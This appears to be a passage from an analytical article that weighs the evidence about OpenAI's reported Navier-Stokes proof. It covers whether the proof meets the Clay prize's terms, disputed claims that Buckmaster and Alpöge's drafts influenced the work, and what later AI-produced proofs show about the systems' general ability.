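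So the options are not exact opposites, and OpenAI's theorem could be true even if every fluid that nobody stirs stays smooth forever. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". Three days after the announcement, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" and its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

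The answer therefore depends on what "meant" means. OpenAI very probably proved what Clay's text asks for. If it didn't, the most likely reason is an error in the Lean statement, such as a missing condition on the force. An expert could practically settle this by comparing that statement with Fefferman's text. Many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no external force, and they can't learn that by checking OpenAI's proof. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims such a blowup. Readers couldn't yet fully check the result, because the two had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step.

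OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. This is weak evidence of how the company rates the result against the prize's criteria, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes it as the clearest signal. Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so nobody could have collected the money before September 2028. A company in a dispute over credit also has reasons not to claim a million dollars, particularly when the computing cost several times as much.

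### Where the ideas came from

A checked proof provides no evidence about where its ideas came from. Lean checks only the file, and the same file would compile whether the agents worked out every idea themselves or took the central idea from someone's private draft. The likelihood ratio between those explanations is therefore exactly 1, and checking the proof again with better software wouldn't change it.

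OpenAI admits that other people's work had some influence, and says the rumour that started its effort turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about the pair's work. Even a vague rumour of success is useful to a rival, because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

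The disagreement is about more specific help. Buckmaster's main evidence is that both teams used smooth forcing, an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof follows a similar method. Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

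The weight of this match depends on how likely a team that hadn't seen the drafts was to choose the same method. Suppose a team that had seen them would certainly have used forcing. If a team that hadn't seen them had a one in 20 chance of using it, the match multiplies the odds of a leak by 20. If the chance was one in two, the match only doubles the odds. OpenAI's description of its effort supports the higher chance. OpenAI told separate groups of agents to work on A and B and on C and D, and a solver working on C and D would naturally try a force. The agents could also search a saved copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. A match in an unpublished detail, such as an odd lemma or a shared mistake, would be far stronger evidence of a leak, since neither Clay's text nor the published papers could explain it.

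The drafts could also have reached the model through its training. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept them in Codex throughout the project, and OpenAI trains its models on some user data. The dates don't rule this out, since the pair had their Euler result on August 15 and OpenAI began training the new model on August 28. During the effort, OpenAI also switched the agents to a version that had been trained further. Live Science notes that it's unclear whether Buckmaster had a business or personal account, which may determine whether OpenAI could use his drafts for training.

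In September, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. It later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training."

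The second statement is much stronger, but it comes from an investigation that an interested party designed and carried out. To use invented numbers, if such an investigation would clear the company 95% of the time when it had done nothing wrong and 50% of the time when the drafts had got through, the result would favour OpenAI by a factor of 1.9. OpenAI could raise the real factor by publishing how the investigators traced the data.

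Buckmaster told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew more than it said. But in his original statement, he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything."

Both sides say that on September 6, the day before Buckmaster went public, OpenAI offered to recognise the pair's priority. The offer can't have been a response to his public allegation, but The Next Web treats it as one when it suggests that a company that thought the allegation baseless would not have made such an offer within days.

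Several records could show which of the two explanations is right. The dated prompts would show what OpenAI's researchers told the agents, and OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see them. The prompts would not show what the model was trained on, so an outside investigator would also need the list of training data and the settings of the pair's accounts. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

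A more direct test would be to repeat the effort with a model trained without the pair's sessions, using a copy of the internet saved before September 7. A success would show that the system could have produced the proof without the drafts, but a failure would be less informative because the first success might have needed some luck. The test would also be expensive, as NPR estimates that the Navier-Stokes computation alone would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, and retraining the model would add to that.

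A dispute over an enzyme system raises the same question about Anthropic. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that the company credited Claude with helping to discover the system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show that the enzymes work as described, but they would give the same results whoever had the idea. Useful evidence about who had it would be the dates when the group shared each finding and a record of what Claude could access when it made its suggestion.

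The public evidence on Navier-Stokes doesn't justify much confidence either way about the drafts. It does establish that the rumour set off the effort, so the effort was not independent in every sense.

### Can the system do such work in general?

A valid proof of a famous open problem is conclusive evidence that the system, with the people and computers supporting it, could solve that problem once. It is weaker evidence about how the system will do on the next problem. To judge that, an overseer would want to know how often the system fails.

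OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one in September. The researchers took agents off the other five once the Euler result made Navier-Stokes look promising, so those attempts are not quite failures. The agents produced 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in the whole effort, about 43% of them on Navier-Stokes.

People also chose the problems, divided them into variants, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings from one group to another. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

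Other than a general ability, the best explanation for the proof is that Navier-Stokes was already close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who later joined OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Forcing already existed as a method, and two people with AI assistants were making rapid progress with it. Perhaps the system can solve problems that mathematicians have nearly solved, if OpenAI spends millions of dollars, but can do much less on problems where they have made less progress.

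Later results weaken this explanation but do not rule it out. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, so Navier-Stokes was not an isolated success. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

The unformalised manuscripts deserve less trust than if OpenAI had never tried to formalise any. Suppose that 90% of the 722 proofs are right, and that OpenAI tried to formalise them all and succeeded with 60% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. A manuscript without a Lean proof would then have a 78% chance of being right, rather than 90%. The drop would be smaller if OpenAI had skipped many of the proofs because of the cost.

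On October 26 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, namely that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five outside physicists it had convened considered what to do with it. On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

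This case also fits the idea of a ripe problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such starting point, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

The November results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture on November 23. The next day OpenAI released nine more papers, one of which claims to settle how fast large matrices can be multiplied, a question open since 1969. Root.cz reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are generalisations of matrices. If that is right, the systems may be developing new methods as well as finishing old research programmes. Lean proofs accompany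 the main claims, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

By early December, there was strong evidence that OpenAI's systems could repeatedly solve major open problems. Nobody outside the company could say how often the systems failed, how much human guidance they needed, or whether they would do as well on problems that someone else had chosen. FrontierMath Erdős could provide some of this information because it allows one attempt at each problem on a fixed list, but its official run in the autumn tested Astra, not the more capable model behind the Navier-Stokes proof.
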